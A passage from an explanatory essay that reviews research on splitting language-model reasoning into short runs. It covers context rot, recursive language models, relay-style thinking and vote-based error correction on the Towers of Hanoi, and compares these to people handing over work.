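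The source of the main idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the run is better evidence that many copies can carry out a promising plan than that they can come up with one.

### How a long run differs from a long deliberator

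A language model's long run is a poor stand-in for a person who thinks for years. The single run that used 1,462 tokens wrote about 1,000 words, which a person could read in four minutes. Even 10,000 tokens are only about 7,000 words. A person who studies a subject for a year also gets better at it, whereas a model in these experiments can use what it has written, but its trained abilities don't change during a run. None of the matched-budget studies therefore tests the long deliberator's greatest advantage, the chance to learn something that takes months to learn.

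Handing over work is also much easier for a model than for a person. Nearly everything a model carries from one token to the next depends on the text in view, so a fresh copy that receives the whole text can continue as the first would have done. A series of such copies is therefore equivalent to one long run. People, however, lose their unwritten hunches at every hand-over, so the success of models that build on their earlier attempts may overstate how well short-lived copies of a person would do.

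With these reservations, the experiments support the idea that extra thinking explains most of what a team of copies gains over one short answer. Voting without discussion captures most of the benefit, and a single run with the same limit on thinking usually matches the team. But performance also depends on whether later attempts can use earlier ones. With the same limit of 24,576 tokens, Qwen3-235B solved 23 problems under one of these arrangements and 9 under the other.

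More thinking also doesn't make up for information that copies fail to pass on. In another part of the PACE experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the best of four candidates. Each copy saw the evidence that favoured a wrong candidate but only a third of the evidence for the right one. After debating, the team was right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing, using 23,604 tokens per question. A single run that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time using 777 tokens. The copies mentioned all their separate pieces of evidence on only 6% of the questions. A larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, got all 50 of its questions right when one run had all the evidence and none when the evidence was divided. Private reasoning that the other copies couldn't read made up 94% of its text.

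## When does splitting work among short runs of a model help?

Copies of Llama gave very poor answers when each had only part of the evidence, while a single run that had all of it did well. But models often work less reliably when their context contains a lot of text, a decline researchers call context rot, so a short run with a clean context can do better than a long one.

### Why long contexts hurt

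In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input, unrelated essays in the middle, and the question at the end. They also asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, to separate failures of reading from failures of reasoning. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on such problems fell by 24.2%.

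Even blank space can do this. In one example, the input gives x₁ = 100 and x₂ = x₁, and the question is what x₃ equals if x₃ = x₂ + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model's output gave x₂ as 100 and then stated that the value of x₂ was missing. The effect varies, though. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost seven points on school mathematics, while Gemini gained six.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that when a model looks something up in its input, the problem is competing information, not length. A small Qwen model had to find the code in a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". It was right at least 96% of the time when the sentence was surrounded by up to 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. When other sentences about secret codes filled the same space, and some gave the river a different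 code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

Liu explains this by how a model divides its attention. Each token in view gets a relevance score, s, and its share of the attention is:

`share = eˢ / (sum of eˢ over all tokens in view)`

Suppose the right sentence has a weight (eˢ) of 100. A thousand irrelevant tokens with weights of 0.01 add only 10 to the total, so the sentence keeps 91% of the attention. If there are instead two rival sentences with weights of 100 each, its share falls to 33%. In Liu's 126,473 trials on five small models, this share predicted failures much better than length did.

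The test is somewhat unfair, because nothing in the text marks 4821 as the right code and even a perfect reader couldn't be sure of it. Liu also accepts that length may hurt reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space cut one model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, although ordinary filler text lowered it by less than two points. Still, the finding about rivals matters for long runs, since a model that has tried three approaches to a problem has three sets of partly contradictory results in its context.

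### Searches that end too early

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found something similar in larger models. They gave four open models questions that take many searches to answer. As failed searches accumulated, the models increasingly stopped long before their context was full, either reporting that they couldn't find the answer or giving a wrong one marked as uncertain. This happened even on questions that the same model usually solved. Prompting Qwen3.5 to continue reduced such endings only from 53.4% to 53.0% on 100 questions sampled from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches.

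Clearing the context did help. One method replaces the accumulated text with a summary, as in a relay. Another hands parts of the search to fresh runs that return only their results, as in a tree. The table shows results on the same sample:

| Method | Qwen3.5: correct | Qwen3.5: searches and other tool calls | GLM-4.7: correct | GLM-4.7: searches and other tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One growing context | 35.0% | 21.7 | 33.8% | 27.7 |
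| Summaries when the text gets long | 46.6% | 57.7 | 49.0% | 62.8 |
| Fresh runs for parts of the search | 54.0% | 57.4 | 44.0% | 65.8 |

The better methods also did more than twice as much searching, so the table doesn't compare methods doing equal work. A clean context seems to help largely by getting the model to do more work. Xia and colleagues also tried running the ordinary method several times, discarding the runs that gave up or expressed doubt, and choosing among the remaining answers. On question sets where fewer runs gave up, this approach matched or beat the methods that clear the context, with the same number of tool calls. So making several fresh attempts at the whole question can sometimes replace splitting it into parts.

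### How a recursive language model works

A model that has to read ten million tokens can't fit them into its context at all. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, proposed keeping the text outside the model:

1. A program stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only the input's length, its first few characters and instructions for accessing it.
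2. The model writes code to inspect the input, for example by printing a passage, searching for a word or cutting the text into pieces.
3. The code can call a model on each piece. A short loop can start thousands of calls, each with a clean context.
4. The session stores the replies in further variables. The top model sees only the beginning of whatever its code prints.
5. The model writes more code in response, until it has an answer.

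The variable is a pointer in Ought's sense, because the model can pass on a text it has never read. By contrast, in Yang and colleagues' recursive model, which is behind the exponential-time theorem, each run writes out its sub-questions itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on several tasks. One gives the model 1,000 documents and a question that requires combining several of them. A labelling task asks about a long list of entries and requires classifying nearly all of them. A harder version asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition. The table gives scores out of 100:

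| Arrangement | Documents (6–11 million tokens) | Labelling (131,000 tokens) | Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text stored outside, no calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they don't fit into its context. Storing them outside the context accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and an ordinary coding program that kept them in a file scored 94.0 without this kind of recursion. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) separates storage from recursion by having a model write programs to examine a stored text without requiring it to call itself.

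Calls matter more for the labelling and pairs tasks, where the text fits into GPT-5's context and the comparison with the plain model is fairer. Code can count labels but can't easily determine what an entry means. Calls let the model have every entry read separately, where otherwise it had to rely on keywords.

These comparisons did not use equal budgets. A labelling question cost $0.43 on average with one level of calls and $0.14 with GPT-5 alone, so for the same money GPT-5 alone could have answered three times and taken a majority vote. The calls also went to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker model, so the helpers weren't strictly copies and the prices probably understate the extra labour. With only 50 labelling questions and 20 questions on pairs, small differences in score are weak evidence, but extra attempts alone seem unlikely to raise a score from 0.1 to 58.

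The model chose how to split each task, though its instructions included worked examples. Examples improved both its first attempt at splitting and its final score, even when they came from an unrelated task.

### More levels, more chances to go wrong

GPT-5's score on pairs rose with every added level of calls, but Qwen3-Coder's labelling score fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two and 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues blame mistakes in the code Qwen3-Coder wrote. Such mistakes can occur in more places when each helper also has to write code.

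In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated two of the tests with other models and added a second level of calls. The look-up task is to find one fact in a long text.

| Arrangement | DeepSeek v3.2: look-up | Kimi K2: look-up | DeepSeek v3.2: labelling | Kimi K2: labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| One level of calls | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
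| Two levels of calls | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

According to an appendix, the plain DeepSeek model had found answers but scored 0.0 because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. The jump to 42.1 with recursion, which looks like recursion's best result, may therefore overstate its benefit. Each score comes from a single run on 20 questions, so the drop from 42.1 to 33.7 could be chance.

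The evidence is clearer for tasks that the plain models already did well. Splitting these made the results worse and took far longer. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds per look-up on its own, 89.3 seconds with one level of calls and 344.5 with two. Wang didn't match budgets here either, but the split versions scored lower despite using more resources. In one case, DeepSeek was asked to find "magic numbers" in a text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. The wording of the question may have contributed, since it asked for the magic numbers "for unknown".

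### Are models held back by poor management?

Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, argue that people underestimate language models because they use them badly. Their example is LongCoT, a 2026 benchmark of problems made of many connected sub-problems. Models can solve the sub-problems separately but often fail on the whole. The benchmark's creators found that recursive language models mostly did worse than plain ones, and concluded that the recursive models would need special training.

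Zhang and Khattab tried GPT-5.2 on a smaller, easier set of 500 problems. The recursive version did better overall but much worse in mathematics and computer science. Its records showed that it often tried every possibility until it ran out of time. It sometimes split a problem sensibly, but rarely checked whether its helpers' answers were right. Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, read these records overnight and write advice, including an example of how to split an invented problem.

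| Percentage solved | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive version | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive version with advice | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The advice raised the score by 15 points without changing the model, which supports the claim about management. Similar advice generally made the plain model worse. Zhang and Khattab suggest that a model with the right plan for splitting a problem can still lose track when it has to carry out the whole plan in one line of reasoning.

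But the advice came from attempts at the same benchmark, so it may fit these problems unusually well. Nobody gave the plain model an equal budget, and the recursive version could also run code. Code matters most in logic and chess, where a program can do much of the work, and these two subjects account for four-fifths of the gain over GPT-5.2 alone. In mathematics and computer science the gain was about six points, which could be chance, since each subject had only about 100 problems. The case study shows that bad splitting can waste a model's ability, but not that good splitting is enough to solve most hard problems.

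### Why a narrow view can teach a better rule

A clean context may also help a model learn. The researchers who proved the exponential-time theorem tested this with David McAllester in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They trained small networks to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to its last digit, 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

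Two networks of the same design learned from the same worked solutions. One saw all the working so far, while the other saw only the sub-problem it was solving and the answers to any calls it had made. With enough training, both were nearly perfect on new expressions of the usual length. Longer ones separated them:

| Length of the working, as a multiple of the training limit | Correct with isolated contexts | Correct with all the working in view |
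|---|---|---|
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2–2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

This happens because seeing more text gives a network more ways to get the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a learner has to recognise strings made of some zeros followed by equally many ones, and trains on all strings of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. Memorising those two is simpler than learning to count and works perfectly in training, but it fails on 000111.

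Yang and colleagues planted such shortcuts. In one test, the final answer in training always equalled a value that appeared deep in the working. When they broke this link, the network with everything in its context still gave that value 92.7% of the time and was right only 7.0% of the time. The network with isolated contexts had no access to the value while producing its answer, and was right 87.3% of the time.

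They also proved a general version for learners that choose the simplest rule that fits their training data. If a rule that uses all the text is simpler than any rule that uses only the sub-problem, the learner's answers must sometimes depend on the surrounding text. The learner may then solve a sub-problem within a larger problem but fail when given the same sub-problem on its own.

This experiment isolates the effect of a narrow view better than the tests with GPT-5, because the networks, the worked solutions and the steps to be learned were the same. But the networks were tiny, and the training data supplied the split. A narrow view also helps only if the sub-problem contains everything that matters. Hiding the rest of a film review from Ought's judges removed clues they needed.

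### A relay with a short memory

In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues split a model's long run into shorter ones but don't split the problem itself. The model thinks for about 8,000 tokens, and then a program clears its context except for the question, the first hundred tokens of its thinking, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens. The model writes another 4,000 tokens before the next break. Five such runs allow 24,000 tokens of thinking in total. The researchers chose where the breaks fall, and the model learned through trial and error what to write before each one.

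They trained a small model in this way on about 40,000 mathematics problems, and trained another copy to think for up to 24,000 tokens in one unbroken run. Here the thinking budgets matched, and the relay did as well as the unbroken run or slightly better on competition mathematics, science questions and programming. A model limited to 8,000 tokens in total scored 5.5% lower than the relay, so the extra thinking helped even though no single run had access to all of it.

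The relay also kept improving when the researchers allowed more thinking than in training, up to 128,000 tokens, whereas the unbroken run levelled off. One likely reason, as in the Go experiment, is that each run in the relay is still about as long as the runs in training. *InftyThink+* (2026) develops a related method in which the model summarises its reasoning before continuing.

Versions that carried forward 1,000 tokens of text did worse than those that carried forward 4,000. Aghajohari and colleagues also looked for a task that would defeat the method, and chose crosswords because the solver has to remember every word already filled in. Without special training, two larger models did about as well in a relay as in one run on 7-by-7 grids, but did worse in the relay on 14-by-14 grids.

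### A million steps without an error

One can divide the work much more finely if the next worker needs very little information. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In experiments the paper cites, single runs of leading models usually failed with more than five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

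Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. Several copies answer the same question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a copy is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the chance that the right answer wins is:

`1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)`

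Suppose p is 0.999 and errors are independent. The chance of getting every move right is then:

| Votes ahead required (k) | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

With k = 3, copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, completed the puzzle without error. MAKER also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were wrong more often and tended to contain the same mistakes. Errors weren't completely independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

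Meyerson and colleagues calculate that longer runs would be much more expensive. If each copy makes m moves before a vote, all m have to match, so the cost grows roughly as 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance that a move is correct. At p = 0.999, runs of 1,000 moves cost 2.7 times as much as single moves, and runs of 10,000 cost about 22,000 times as much. This supports checking often, but not necessarily using short runs, because a long run could also stop for a vote after every move. They didn't test such a run with the same budget.

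The researchers supplied the strategy and the size of the steps because they wanted to test whether models can reliably carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. A short computer program could also solve the puzzle. In early experiments, a version that also let copies propose and vote on ways to split a problem gave promising results on multiplying large numbers.

### When short runs are enough

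Short runs can replace a long one when everything the next run needs fits into a short text. The positions of 20 disks fit, a large, half-finished crossword may not, and no text would be long enough for Christiano's random function.

Splitting work also requires a way to catch errors before other runs build on them. Voting caught errors in the disk moves because the right move was by far the most common answer. Steps that most runs get wrong would need a test, such as running a program or checking a proof.

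Finally, the work needs a known split, unless the runs continue from each other's text. People supplied the split for the disks and the expressions. Models found it themselves for the long lists, where treating each entry separately is an obvious choice, but they did badly on LongCoT's mathematics problems until they had advice. Good checks can partly make up for not knowing how to split the work, since copies can try several splits and keep one that works.

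### What carries over to people

A clean context partly corrects a weakness of models that people don't share. A model's abandoned attempts stay in its context until something removes them, whereas a person forgets many of the details and can put old notes away. People do get stuck on failed ideas, but someone deliberating for a long time can start again on a blank sheet and keep the skills they have learned. The benefits of a clean context are therefore weaker evidence for using short-lived human copies than for using short runs of a model.

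Handing over work also takes people longer than it takes models. The 4,000 tokens that pass between runs in the relay are about 2,800 words. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 11 minutes to read them, leaving four minutes of a fifteen-minute shift. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that human reasoning may also need only a short state, because people write down the results they need later. That may be true of a calculation, but it is hard to infer from written reasoning the hunches its author left out.

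Human copies could solve the disk puzzle. If each move took a minute and three copies voted on it, the puzzle would take about 52,000 hours of labour and two years of round-the-clock work. But the copies would need the strategy in advance. A person who started without one might notice after a few dozen moves that the smallest disk moves every second turn, but copies who each saw only one move could not.
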